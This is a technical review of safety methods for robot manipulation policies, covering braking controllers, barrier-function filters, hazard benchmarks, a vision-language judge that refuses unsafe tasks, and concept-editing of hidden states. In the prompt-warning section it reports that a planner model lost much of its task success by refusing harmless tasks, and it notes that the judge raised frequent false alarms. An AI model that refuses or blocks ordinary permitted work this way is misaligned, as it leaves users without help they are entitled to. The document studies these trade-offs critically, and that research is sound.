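A hand at 1.6 metres a second covers 24 cm in that time, and the gripper covers just under 4 cm. The robot must therefore start braking when the hand is about 28 cm away, plus an allowance for measurement error and 1.6 cm for every 10 milliseconds of sensor delay. If the robot moves at half the speed, the required distance is about 15 cm. The robot can therefore keep moving slowly while a hand stays 20 cm away, and it speeds up again along the same path when the hand withdraws.

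### Two rules about contact

A robot that sorts blocks next to a person never needs to touch them, but a robot that takes a block from someone's hand may have to. PACS handles both cases with one condition. Let $C_{\text{robot}}$ and $C_{\text{person}}$ be the regions that each could occupy, and $T_{\text{robot}}$ the robot's kinetic energy. At every moment of the checked trajectory,

$$C_{\text{robot}} \cap C_{\text{person}} = \varnothing \quad \text{or} \quad T_{\text{robot}} \le T_{\text{safe}} .$$

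Under the stricter rule, speed and separation monitoring, $T_{\text{safe}}$ is zero, so the robot must be fully stopped whenever contact is possible. The person may still touch the stopped robot. The other rule, power and force limiting, allows contact while the robot is moving if its energy is below a threshold for pain and injury.

The threshold depends on the body part and on whether the person can move away. Römer and colleagues use 0.265 joules for a hand that is free to move and 0.014 joules for one the robot could clamp against something. For a fork near the face, they allow 0.001 joules, with the eye as the worst case. Since kinetic energy is $\tfrac12 mv^2$, an arm with an effective mass of 3 kilograms could touch a free hand at 42 cm/s, a clamped hand at 10 cm/s and the face at less than 3 cm/s.

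Thumm and colleagues use the same reachability analysis to distinguish the two kinds of hand contact. Clamping is possible only if the hand could touch both the robot and a fixed surface, or two parts of the robot. The software rules it out if the gap is wider than the hand, or if the part of the robot that could touch the hand is moving away from the surface. Without this distinction, the software would have to treat every possible contact as clamping. An earlier version, described in *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), slowed the robot to 5 millimetres a second before any contact.

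### What braking cost in simulation

Römer and colleagues tested PACS on three simulated tasks (Lift, Can and Square), adding a ball that moves across the table in set patterns. For each task, they trained a diffusion policy on 200 demonstrations and ran 100 trials per method. The results table gives task success rates.

| Method | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe controller | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
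| PACS trajectory, braking off ("OFF") | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| CBF filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Braking, one action at a time, no moving contact | 0.97 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Braking, one action at a time, energy limit | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| PACS, no moving contact | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| PACS, energy limit | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

In the "OFF" row, the program computes the same trajectory as PACS but never makes a failsafe stop, so comparing it with the two PACS rows isolates the effect of braking. Braking did not measurably lower success.

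The drop from 0.91 to 0.70 has a different cause. The policy outputs gripper movements, which the unsafe controller follows directly. All the other methods first convert them into joint angles, and Römer and colleagues attribute most of the loss on Square to small errors in that conversion. The unsafe controller also carried out eight actions per chunk for 50 milliseconds each, while the settings listed for the simulated policy are two actions of 100 milliseconds. So "preserves task success" is true of the braking, but the complete system's success rate was still about 20 percentage points lower than that of the controller it replaced.

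The CBF filter also worked in joint space, so its 0.04 should be compared with 0.70. If it handled actions one at a time, as such filters usually do, some of the loss may come from that, since braking one action at a time lost 26 to 29 points even without leaving the path. But that can't explain the result on Lift, where one-at-a-time braking succeeded in 97 or 94 trials out of 100 and the CBF filter succeeded in 11.

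### Three tasks with people

The hardware tests used a seven-jointed arm and policies trained on 50 demonstrations per task. These policies output changes in joint angles, so their outputs needed no conversion. In Sorting, the robot put red blocks into a box while a person took the green ones, and was not allowed to touch the person while moving. In Handover, it took a block from a moving hand. In Feeding, it put a fork with food into a mouth and pulled the fork out. The counted Feeding trials used a printed face with the mouth cut out, and a real person took part only in a demonstration.

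Besides the diffusion policy, Römer and colleagues tested a small VLA called SmolVLA on Handover. Each success rate comes from 30 trials.

| Task and policy | Success without PACS | Success with PACS | Time in violation without PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, diffusion policy | 77% | 80% | 67% |
| Handover, diffusion policy | 100% | 97% | 32% |
| Handover, SmolVLA | 77% | 80% | 41% |
| Feeding, diffusion policy | 63% | 63% | 85% |

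With PACS, the robot never broke its safety rule. Without it, the robot broke the rule in every trial, so no trial counted as a safe success. Römer and colleagues define a collision as an overlap between the two reachable regions, so a violation means that the robot was moving too fast for a contact that could have happened, whether or not it did. They conclude that imitation alone cannot teach safe behaviour around moving objects. The result is weak evidence for that claim, because a careful human operator might well fail the same test.

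Thirty trials cannot rule out a loss of 10 percentage points on any one task, but the pooled rates of 79% and 80% make a large overall loss unlikely.

Römer and colleagues also ran a CBF filter on Sorting, where it completed 43% of trials, compared with 80% for PACS. Plots of the gripper's path show that the CBF filter pushed the gripper outside the area the demonstrations covered. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds, and successful trials with the CBF filter averaged 35.8 seconds, compared with 32.6 for PACS. With nobody at the table, PACS was faster than sending the actions straight to the controller (21.7 seconds compared with 25.2) because it times the motion to the arm's limits.

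### Why the same kind of filter raised success elsewhere

AEGIS is also a CBF filter. Hu and colleagues found that it raised π0.5's success on SafeLIBERO from 57.8% to 67.5% in tests with the full set of actions. A filter raises the success rate when it prevents collisions that would have ruined an episode, and lowers it when its corrections push the policy so far off its intended path that it fails. The two benchmarks differ in how often each of these happens.

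In SafeLIBERO, a collision often ruins the task because the obstacle falls onto the target or hides it. Collisions evidently did not have this effect in the tests by Römer and colleagues, since the unsafe controller succeeded in 91% of trials with nothing to stop it from hitting the ball. A filter therefore had little room to improve task success. This is probably the largest part of the explanation.

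The obstacle's motion matters too. A CBF filter may push the arm aside every time a rolling ball crosses the table, when waiting would have been enough, whereas a stationary bottle requires only one detour. But filtering doesn't necessarily lower task success when obstacles move. When Park and colleagues added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, average task success was about 69% both without a filter and with their own, which tracks the obstacles. With static obstacles, their filter raised it from 56% to 69%. Their moving obstacles stopped after only a second and a half, so they interfered less than a ball that keeps moving.

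The controllers also differed. AEGIS adjusts the gripper's velocity, which is what π0.5 outputs in that benchmark, and the simulator's controller moves the joints. In the other study, the joint-space conversion explains the drop from 0.91 to 0.70, but the filter caused the further drop from 0.70 to 0.04.

Huang and colleagues tested an AEGIS-type filter on π0.5, using a real arm and stationary obstacles. They trained the policy on demonstrations with no obstacle in the way, then placed one on the direct path in every test. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

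| Task and policy | Without a filter | With a filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sponge into basket, π0.5 | 30% | 5% |
| Close a drawer, π0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| Sponge into basket, GR00T N1.5 | 35% | 40% |
| Close a drawer, GR00T N1.5 | 70% | 40% |

The filter prevented every collision, and the unfiltered policies collided every time. Yet π0.5 almost stopped completing its tasks. A static obstacle and gripper-level control are therefore not enough to make a CBF filter helpful, even with the same model that benefited in SafeLIBERO. GR00T, trained on the same demonstrations, coped much better on the sponge task, so the policy's ability to recover matters as well. (Two of the paper's authors also worked on PACS.)

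The AEGIS results show some sign of the same loss. On the Long suite with full actions, the filter lowered success from 54.3% to 46.3%. In the tests by Park and colleagues, however, a filter modelled on AEGIS barely changed success on that suite when the obstacle stood still. *RAIL* (2024), an earlier reachability filter for imitation policies, prevented all collisions and sometimes increased success, but some tasks took longer because the policy and the filter conflicted.

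The two sets of results are therefore compatible. A filter that changes the path is useful when collisions wreck the task and the policy can recover from a detour, while braking is better when the obstacle will soon move away on its own. Nobody has yet tested PACS and AEGIS with the same policy on the same tasks, so we can only guess how much each difference contributes.

### When braking is not enough

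PACS cannot take the gripper round a stationary obstacle, such as the wine bottle. While the arm waits, the policy keeps producing new chunks from nearly the same image. One of them might lead round the bottle, but a policy that has learned only the direct route will keep producing that route. A person's hand resting beside the bowl blocks the arm in the same way. Römer and colleagues designed the method for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work on replanning.

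The proof also assumes that a stopped robot is safe, which isn't always true. An arm that has pinned somebody's hand against the table may keep pressing after it stops. Thumm and colleagues limit the peak force in the first half second of contact and leave the lasting force to a separate reaction, such as backing away. They also assume that people do not move into a harmful contact, but a fork that stops in front of a face can still injure someone who leans forward. If a robot stops while tilting a jug, the liquid keeps pouring.

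The guarantee requires measuring people's positions and setting a speed limit that they never exceed. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system, which few kitchens have, but they say laser scanners or depth cameras would also work. Someone snatching a falling cup may move faster than the assumed limit of 1.6 metres a second. Doubling the limit would cover more such movements, but in the example above it would increase the hand's share of the braking distance from 24 to 48 cm. The robot would then spend much of its time waiting for people who are not reaching for anything.

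The base policy also has to tolerate slow motion. If it receives the arm's speed as an input, an arm at rest halfway to the bowl is an unfamiliar state, because the demonstrators never paused there. Römer and colleagues therefore gave their real-world policies only camera images and joint angles. Many recent VLAs have the same inputs, but a frozen policy that also uses speed may fail after a stop, and an engineer can't remove that input without retraining. Leaving out speed may not be strictly necessary, since the simulated policy received positions from the last two time steps, from which a network could work out the speed, and braking didn't measurably harm it.

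Tasks that depend on timing are a harder case. A robot that tosses an object into a bin, or picks one off a moving belt, can follow the right path and still fail because it arrives late.

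## Hazards that geometry does not describe

Suppose a robot carries a full mug of water across a desk, 40 cm above an open laptop. A filter with a one-centimetre margin computes 39 cm of clearance and lets every command through, although a jolt could spill the water onto the keyboard. The danger depends on what is in the mug and what is under it, and a function $h$ built from distances includes neither.

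Once someone has recognised the danger, an engineer can often write it as geometry after all. The region to avoid is then the whole column of air above the laptop. Let $d$ be the horizontal distance in metres from the mug to the laptop's edge, negative while the mug is over the laptop, and let $\theta$ be the mug's tilt. Two functions cover the case:

$$h_{\text{column}} = d - 0.05, \qquad h_{\text{tilt}} = \theta_{\max} - \theta .$$

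The first constraint keeps the mug 5 cm to the side of the laptop, and the second keeps it nearly level. The filter's quadratic program can enforce both. With AEGIS's constants, a mug moving straight at the laptop at full speed would start to slow 7 cm from the edge. The column has flat sides and no top, so the arm can't lift the mug over it as it could over a bottle. If the destination is directly behind the laptop, the filter may well stop the arm.

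The system still needs a way to produce the rule. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) addresses this step from understanding a scene to safeguarding the motion. For each object the cameras detect, a language model could, for example, answer whether the robot may carry water above it. Each "no" would add the space above that object to the constraints. The filter won't protect the laptop if the model overlooks it, and the robot will make an unnecessary detour if the mug is empty, which a camera at table height may not show.

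Constraints on the path don't help when the instruction itself is the hazard. If a user asks the robot to push a fork into a power strip, every route ends at the power strip, so the robot has to decline. An open bag of sweets is also difficult, because it is very hard to write down a function of the bag's shape and contents that predicts a spill, even though anyone can recognise one.

### Scenes that differ only in their meaning

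A robot that fails to push a fork into a power strip may have missed the slot rather than declined the task. *HAZARDARENA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with pairs of simulated scenes that require much the same movement. In one pair, the safe task is to put a power bank on a tray, and the unsafe task is to put it on a stove. A policy that can do the safe task but doesn't do the unsafe one may be responding to the danger.

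The benchmark has 51 scenarios in seven categories of hazard, and the main tests use ten pairs. Each episode can pass three milestones. An "attempt" means the gripper has come within 10 cm of the relevant object. A "commit" means the gripper or the object it holds has reached the position just before the harm, such as the space around a socket. "Success" means the robot has finished the task, which in an unsafe scene means the harm is complete.

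Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs on 1,000 demonstrations of the safe tasks and none of the unsafe ones. π0 then completed 36% of the safe tasks and 33% of the unsafe ones. It reached the commit stage in 61% of the unsafe episodes. Nearly half of the episodes that reached this stage ended without the full harm only because the robot dropped something or missed.

OpenVLA-OFT completed about 6% of the unsafe tasks and only 7% of their safe twins, averaged over the ten pairs. A benchmark without the safe twins would have counted its general inability to complete tasks as safety.

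Policies saved early in training completed few tasks, harmful or harmless, and further training raised both success rates together. Chen and colleagues call this hazard amplification. The result is less strange than the term makes it sound, because a policy that learns only to carry out instructions also gets better at carrying out harmful ones, and nothing in behaviour cloning would prevent that.

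### A warning in the prompt

The easiest countermeasure is to put a warning before the user's instruction. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested one as a baseline for its own method. The warning was an instruction to check for physical harm, property damage, fire and similar dangers, to refuse or choose a safer alternative, and to put safety before the task. This baseline needed no training or safety data.

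The test used LIBERO tasks with rewritten instructions, such as one to put a can of gasoline on a stove. OpenVLA carried out 84.7% of the harmful instructions without the warning and 41.2% with it. For π0.5, the share fell from 86.3% to 44.5%. Success on harmless tasks also fell, from 78.6% to 67.4% for OpenVLA and from 79.4% to 69.2% for π0.5.

The warning roughly halved the harm, but it is unclear how much of this reduction came from refusal. These VLAs output only motions and learned from short commands, so a paragraph of safety advice is an unfamiliar input. The scoring counts an episode as safe whenever the robot fails to complete the harmful action, so a policy that was merely confused by the extra text would also look safer. The loss of ten or eleven percentage points on harmless tasks suggests that the text did cause some confusion.

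A vision-language model that plans household tasks in words can refuse properly. Wen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL the same kind of warning on the IS-Bench benchmark, and its task success fell from 66.5% to 29.8%, largely because it refused too often. They also report that its "safe success rate" rose from 27.3% to 67.9%. They define this rate as the share of tasks completed safely, but that share cannot exceed the 29.8% of tasks that were completed. If the rate refers only to completed tasks, the share of all tasks completed safely hardly changed, from about 18% to 20%.

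### A judge that can stop the arm

Chen and colleagues had a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-32B, check the task, without changing the VLA's prompt. This judge receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the planned interaction, such as "insert" or "pour". It returns a risk score, a brief reason, and a decision to allow or refuse the task. After a refusal, the program replaces the VLA's actions with a command to hold still. The program can also open the gripper, but that would be unsafe if the robot were holding a mug of water over a laptop.

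The judge takes about three seconds to return a verdict, and an arm that receives 20 commands a second receives 60 in that time. The program therefore requests a verdict at the start and about every 20 control steps after that, and uses the latest one in between. This is acceptable if the danger is in the instruction, because the first verdict covers it. A danger that arises halfway through the task, such as a child reaching for the knife, is harder for the judge to detect in time.

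The table gives the judge's recall (the share of hazardous scenes it refused) and its false-alarm rate (the share of safe scenes it refused).

| Type of hazard | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 100% | 5% |
| Fire | 100% | 33% |
| Privacy | 100% | 0% |
| Personal injury | 93% | 22% |
| Food | 75% | 0% |
| Chemical | 73% | 13% |
| Property | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 77% | 10% |

The judge caught none of the property hazards. When the task was to throw away valuables, it classed the action as harmless, gave it a risk score of 0.1, and allowed it. The prompt's wording may partly explain this, since it tells the judge to assess whether the next step "could cause harm", and throwing away a wallet injures nobody. An engineer could add a sentence about people's belongings, but would first have to notice that the prompt doesn't cover them.

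False alarms may be the larger practical problem. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, a judge with the average rates in the table would refuse about 100 harmless requests per thousand and catch the hazardous one about three times in four. Users would probably switch the judge off. The false alarm rate in a home may be lower, because the safe scenes in HazardArena deliberately resemble dangerous ones. Still, a 33% false alarm rate for fire hazards would be a nuisance to anyone who wants help with cooking.

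Most of the judge's information seems to come from the instruction. Across all scenes, recall was 83% and the false alarm rate was 14% when the judge had both text and image. With text alone they were 92% and 25%, and with the image alone 24% and 13%. The image therefore mainly helps the judge recognize harmless scenes. This is a problem in the case of the mug and the laptop, because the instruction would be something like "put the mug on the shelf" and would not mention what lies along the way.

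The recall figures may also be somewhat inflated. The judge's prompt has a field for the task name, and if the program fills it in, a name like "spike drinkware" reveals part of the answer. The tables measure the judge's verdicts on scenes but not whether those verdicts arrive before the arm reaches the commit stage, and how much harm the judge prevents depends on that timing.

By the strict definition the judge is training-free, though it does depend on what the makers of the vision-language model taught it about danger.

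### Training the policy to back away

The same benchmark allows a comparison with training. For each unsafe instruction, a motion planner generates demonstrations in which the arm begins the task, approaches the object and then returns to its rest position before the commit stage, so nobody has to operate a robot near a hazard. Chen and colleagues mixed these with an equal number of safe demonstrations and trained the policies by ordinary imitation, without the costs and multipliers that SafeVLA uses.

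| Policy | Demonstrations | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks completed | Unsafe episodes that reached commit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | Safe tasks only | 25% | 22% | 44% |
| VLA-Adapter | With refusals | 26% | 1% | 3% |
| π0 | Safe tasks only | 36% | 33% | 61% |
| π0 | With refusals | 36% | 4% | 6% |

The commit rates are the more convincing result because they fell as steeply as the completion rates, so the policies stopped well before the harm instead of just failing at the end. Performance on safe tasks did not drop.

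On a real arm, with 100 trials per instruction, π0 completed 39.6% of the unsafe tasks after training on safe demonstrations and 0.4% after training with refusals. Its success rates on safe tasks were 46.0% and 47.4%, respectively. The experimenters used harmless substitutes, such as a soft mannequin for a baby and a disconnected power strip. The rate of throwing away valuables, a hazard of the kind that the judge never caught, fell from 41% to zero.

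The extra work was small for a developer who had to adapt the policy anyway. Both versions of π0 were trained for the same 20,000 steps, and the planner produced the refusals automatically. But someone first had to build the scenes and decide which instructions were unsafe.

The refusals also appear to come from the same ten pairs of tasks as the tests, so the results show that a policy can learn to refuse particular hazards, but not how it would respond to a new one. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly in pairs that looked nearly alike, such as handing a safe or an unsafe object to a baby. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy had learned surface patterns, in which case a power strip of an unfamiliar shape might not trigger a refusal. A judge with general knowledge would probably protect better in such cases, and it can also supervise a policy that has learned some refusals.

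### Monitors that decide when to look closer

Running the judge only when a lighter monitor detects a problem can reduce computation. *Adaptive Safety Probing for Resource-Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models* does this with a probe that reads the frozen VLA's hidden states and predicts the position of the object the arm is about to grasp. Training the probe requires recordings of successful episodes but no safety labels. The system also computes which parts of the image drive the action, much as KNOWS does to find its target. It runs more computationally demanding checks only if it detects a violation, a mismatch with the intended target or an uncertain movement.

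In simulation this made the system up to 40% faster than one that always runs its checks. The speedup is not evidence of safety. A hazard that doesn't set off the monitor never reaches the judge, so the system misses any hazard that either one misses. If the monitor flagged 80% of hazardous episodes and the judge caught 83% of those, the system would catch 66% overall.

Probes of this kind are also better at finding failures than hazards. *ProbeAct* (2026) uses one to locate the objects in a task, while a separate program monitors the gripper for failed grasps and placements. When failures recur in one place, a control barrier function steers the arm away from it. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6% to 74.1% on LIBERO-plus, a version of LIBERO with changes in lighting, camera angle and starting position. The paper calls the method training-free, although the probe itself presumably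 had to be trained. Yang and Mokalla's *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models* uses π0.5's internal signals to predict whether the policy will fail a LIBERO task.

These monitors suit accidents caused by bad execution, such as a mug set down half over the edge of a table. If a user asks an arm to put a fork into a power strip and it does so smoothly, nothing would obviously trigger any of them, because the target is correct and the policy's uncertainty about the movement is low.

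### Weakening dangerous concepts

Wen and colleagues try to detect the hazard itself in the VLA's hidden state. They first have a vision-language model list the objects, such as "bowl", "knife" or "gasoline", in a dataset's images and instructions. For each of these concepts, a language model then writes roughly 40 sentences in the style of robot instructions and assigns a harm score $w_i$ between 0 and 1.

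The program feeds these sentences to the VLA with images and records the last hidden state before the action. For each concept, it computes the direction $u_i$ along which these states vary most (their first principal component). With the default of 128 concepts, this takes about 5,000 sentences.

While the robot runs, the program approximates each new hidden state $y$ as a combination of a few of these directions,

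$$y \approx \sum_i c_i u_i ,$$

and adds up the dangerous ones in a score

$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|c_i| .$$

If $s$ exceeds 0.85, it selects the set $K$ of up to eight concepts that contribute most and removes 60% of each from the hidden state:

$$\tilde y = y - 0.6 \sum_{i \in K} c_i u_i .$$

The VLA then computes its action from $\tilde y$. Everything that the dictionary of concepts does not describe stays as it was.

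Some invented numbers show how this can catch a combination. If "gasoline" has a harm score of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.7, it contributes 0.63, which is under the threshold, so the robot may carry the can to the garage. If "stove" adds another 0.25, the total is 0.88 and the program intervenes. But the sum doesn't represent who does what to whom. If "knife" contributes 0.54 and "child" 0.35, the total is 0.89 whether the robot is handing a knife to the child or taking it away.

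On the rewritten LIBERO tasks, SAFE-Dict lowered the share of harmful instructions carried out from 84.7% to 7.8% for OpenVLA and from 86.3% to 9.1% for π0.5. Success on harmless tasks fell by less than three percentage points. The method did much better than the warning in the prompt on both counts. In a further test, weakening only the concept that caused the danger, such as "knife", reduced harm on related tasks by 57 percentage points on average, while success on similar harmless tasks fell by 1.4 points. This is fairly good evidence that the directions correspond to the objects.

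The harm scores seem to matter less than one would expect. When Wen and colleagues set every score to 1, even for harmless objects, the policy still carried out only 8.4% of the harmful instructions. Correct scores mainly preserved performance on ordinary tasks, since without them task success on IS-Bench fell from 59.2% to 52.1%. Some of the safety may therefore come from disturbing the hidden state, regardless of which concept is targeted. It would help to know what the arm does after an intervention, because the test records only whether the robot completed the harm. An arm that took the gasoline to the stove and dropped it there could count as safe, although HazardArena's commit stage would detect this.

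The main weakness, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, is that the dictionary doesn't cover every hazard. With Qwen2.5-VL, a dictionary built from the benchmark's own tasks lowered the harmful share from 73.4% to 10.9%, but one built from a different benchmark lowered it only to 27.6%. The second figure is a better estimate of performance in an unfamiliar kitchen. Any such dictionary might miss a wallet in a bin, because neither object is dangerous.

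SAFE-Dict leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so Wen and colleagues are right that it needs no retraining. But it is not training-free, because its directions are fitted to data. It also isn't strictly true that the method needs no safety dataset, because the harm scores are safety labels, even if a language model wrote all the data and no robot had an accident.

### Editing hidden states before a crash

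Other methods need recordings in which something did go wrong. For *Latent Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2025) collected such recordings by letting simulated drones crash. Their base policy was trained by reinforcement learning to fly small quadrotors among obstacles. The policy is not a VLA, and collisions are not semantic hazards, but the method shows what editing a hidden state more directly can do.

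The simulator records the policy's hidden state at every step and labels it unsafe if a collision follows within a set number of steps, 250 in the final version. A small classifier learns to recognise unsafe states. A second network, trained only on flights that end in a collision, learns to predict the hidden state ten steps later. In use, when the classifier flags a state as unsafe, the program replaces it with the predicted one. The policy then computes its command as though the obstacle were closer, so it turns away earlier.

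Das and colleagues tested this on 2,600 arrangements in which the unedited policy had crashed at least once. Collisions fell from 5,623 to 583, and 2,175 of the flights had none. The share of drones that reached their goal without a collision rose only from 58% to 64%, which means many drones avoided collisions but did not reach their goals. The edit took less than a millisecond on the drones' small onboard processors. They also flew groups of four real drones successfully, but do not report success rates.

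The edit can increase collisions if its settings are wrong. The best version changes only the part of the hidden state that describes neighbours and obstacles. When the program also replaced the part about the drone's own motion, collisions rose to 67,951, twelve times as many as without editing. Predicting 30 steps ahead instead of ten led to 60,547 collisions. Das and colleagues appear to have chosen these settings on the same 2,600 arrangements they report results for, so the edit may work somewhat less well on others.

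This policy keeps its own motion and its surroundings in separate parts of a 30-number state. A VLA's hidden state is far larger, and nobody has shown a comparable separation in one. A more fundamental obstacle is that a VLA that has only imitated successful demonstrations may have no avoidance response to amplify. Exaggerating the danger works on the drone policy because training penalized collisions and the policy learned to avoid them.

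### Learning what a spill looks like

A filter for the open bag needs examples of spills. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) used a bag of small round candies, a robot arm with two cameras, and a diffusion policy for picking up the bag. People label a recorded image as a failure if candies have spilled, which is much easier than estimating how close each image is to a spill.

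The method also needs a world model, a network that compresses the camera images into a latent state $z$ and predicts how an action will change it. Inside this model, a second policy learns to avoid spills through reinforcement learning. This training produces a function $Q(z,a)$ that estimates how safe the robot can stay after taking action $a$, much like the value in ShieldVLA.

Earlier latent safety filters used such a function as a switch. They left the base policy alone until $Q$ fell below a threshold and then handed over to the safety policy, which cares only about not spilling and may never lift the bag. Nakamura and colleagues instead look for the smallest change that keeps enough safety in reserve:

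$$\min_a \|a - a_{\text{nom}}\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ge (1-\gamma)\big(Q(z,a_{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\big).$$

Here $a_{\text{nom}}$ is the nominal action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, and $\epsilon$ is a small allowance for errors. If the safest action has a value of 0.40, with $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.15$, the filter accepts any action with a value of at least 0.35. The program tries about 7,600 actions in 10 milliseconds and picks the acceptable one closest to the nominal action.

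This works only if $Q$ changes gradually. A classifier trained on yes-or-no labels gives nearly the same output for every safe image and then jumps at the spill, so the filter can't tell a slightly risky action from a safe one until it is too late. Nakamura and colleagues therefore train the margin function $\ell(z)$, from which $Q$ is computed, with an additional loss that is in essence

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{failed}}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}[\ell] + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\|\nabla \ell\| - \beta)^2\big].$$

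The first two terms push the values of safe and failed states apart. The last term keeps the slope between them close to a chosen $\beta$, so the values fall steadily from safe to failed states. This requires no extra labels. In a simulated driving test, it reduced the largest jump in $\ell$ between consecutive steps from 1.2 to 0.17.

On the real arm, each filter had 60 trials, 20 from each of three starting positions. A stall means the robot spilled nothing but didn't lift the bag.

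| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted without a spill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the safety policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF without the slope term | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| LatentCBF | 0% | 20% | 80% |

All three filters prevented every spill, but only LatentCBF replaced most of them with successful lifts. With no spills in 60 trials, the true spill rate could still be as high as about 5%. All the stalls with LatentCBF came from one starting position, where the robot failed to lift the bag in 60% of trials. Nakamura and colleagues attribute these stalls to the filter sometimes pushing the policy into out-of-distribution states, as AEGIS did. The policy's training set contained both safe and unsafe ways to grasp the bag, and more trials might have stalled without the safe ones.

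The filter also needs data from the policy it protects. When Nakamura and colleagues trained $Q$ only on the safety policy's own behaviour, its estimates for ordinary task actions were poor. In a separate test with a fixed, unsafe lifting motion, this version of the filter moved the robot erratically and spilled candies in 20% of trials. Since the world model, the margin and $Q$ are all learned approximations, the method offers no formal guarantee.

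LatentCBF keeps the base policy frozen but relies heavily on a safety dataset. Developers have to cause, record and label failures, and those failures have to be visible in the images, as candies on a table are. A camera can't distinguish a glass of water from a glass of clear cleaning fluid. To handle the mug above the laptop, the developers would have to record and label new failures with spilled water.

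## What training adds to an inference-time layer

The work of recording and labelling spills for LatentCBF could have gone into training the policy instead. Sinha and colleagues argue that safety has to enter at every stage: the data, the model's design, its training, its estimates of its own uncertainty, deployment and the hardware. They call guardrails at deployment "a final, complementary layer", and reject the idea that developers can build a capable robot first and make it safe afterwards.

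A filter that checks only the current scene can't catch some of their examples. A robot without a sense of smell can't detect spoiled milk before serving it, and a robot without memory may grip a jar by a lid it loosened earlier. They also warn that a mismatch between a robot's planner and controller can cause unsafe behaviour that neither would produce alone. The same warning applies equally to a policy and its filter.

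### What a layer cannot do

The argument against relying on an inference-time layer alone is that the layer can block or alter an action but can't give the policy a skill it lacks, teach it to recover from an intervention, or enforce a rule nobody has specified.

The claim about skills is largely true. If a policy has learned only the direct route to the bowl, a filter can leave the arm stuck in front of the wine bottle. But safety training supplies a detour only if the data include detours or the policy can find one by trial and error, as in SafeVLA's training.

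The claim about recovery has the best evidence, because π0.5 almost stopped completing its tasks when Huang and colleagues added a filter. Braking avoids this problem only when the robot doesn't need a detour. After a detour, the policy has to continue from wherever the filter left the arm, and changing what it does there requires training.

The claim about unspecified rules is a weaker argument for training. Somebody had to think of the hazards before SafeVLA could penalize them, and the same is true of the refusals in HazardArena. Human demonstrations can pass on a precaution that nobody wrote down, but only if the demonstrators took it. An inference-time layer can also use unwritten knowledge, as the vision-language judge did when it refused electrical hazards.

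*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* compares filters trained for a single constraint with one filter that takes the constraint as a sentence. Both kinds reduced collisions, but when they worked from images, collision rates stayed high on a grabbing task and a wiping task. Somebody still has to state the constraint for the language-conditioned filter, and the filter may not enforce it well.

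Training has a similar limit, since Sinha and colleagues themselves say that no training pipeline will cover every situation a robot may meet. A filter that measures distance treats an object that appears in no dataset like any other obstacle, provided the sensors detect it. The three claims are therefore good reasons to train the policy as well, but not to remove the filter.

### Training the correction into the policy

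Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, take the kind of correction that some inference-time methods apply during denoising and train it into the policy's weights. They need no new demonstrations and no reward for finishing the task, but they do need formulas for what counts as dangerous. For pouring water, one formula is

$$c(s,a) = \big\|(I - zz^\top)\,l\big\|^2 + \beta\,(z^\top l - h)^2,$$

where $l$ is the vector from a point on the cup to the mouth of the bottle, $z$ is the direction of the cup's axis, $h$ is the desired height and $\beta$ is a weight. The first term grows when the bottle is off to one side, and the second when it is too high or too low. Two other formulas penalise a gripper that approaches an object at the wrong angle or with the wrong rotation.

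Let $\mu$ be the base policy and $\lambda_k$ the weight on cost $c_k$. The policy that best balances low cost against staying close to $\mu$ is

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \mu(a \mid s)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_k \lambda_k c_k(s,a)\Big).$$

Suppose the base policy grasps a bottle in one of two ways, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the more likely way has a cost of 2 while the other has none. With $\lambda = 1$, the 0.8 shrinks to $0.8e^{-2} \approx 0.11$, and rescaling gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. A motion with probability zero stays at zero, so in theory this method can't create a missing skill. Consistent with this, Wu and colleagues saw smaller gains for DP3, a weak policy whose failures came mostly from missing skills. On one task with two bottles, its success rate rose only from 4% to 11%.

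The training signal comes from the gradient of the formula's logarithm:

$$\nabla_a \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \nabla_a \log \mu(a \mid s) - \sum_k \lambda_k \nabla_a c_k(s,a).$$

A diffusion network already estimates the first term. The second term is a push away from danger, much like the one OmniGuide adds while the robot runs. PACT uses the push only during training. The current policy runs for some episodes, a program computes the push for the actions it took, and the network learns to output the pushed prediction directly. Wu and colleagues apply the push only in the last 3% of the diffusion time. Starting much earlier often lowered both success and safety, because the action is still mostly random then and poorly predicts the final one.

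Computing the costs requires the objects' positions, which a simulator supplies directly. For the real robot, Wu and colleagues estimated the positions with an extra depth camera and several vision models, and used GPT-4o to choose which costs applied at each stage of a task. PACT still worked when they added errors of about 2 cm to the positions. The finished policy runs without the extra camera, the vision models or GPT-4o.

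Applying the full penalty at once cut the policy's success rate almost to zero. A half-trained policy drifts into unfamiliar states, and without a task reward it doesn't learn to return to familiar ones. PACT therefore raises the penalty in equal steps. Wu and colleagues prove that each ideal update changes the policy by a bounded amount and does not increase the expected cost. But the proof compares the old and new policies on the states the old one visits, so it doesn't fully account for the drift.

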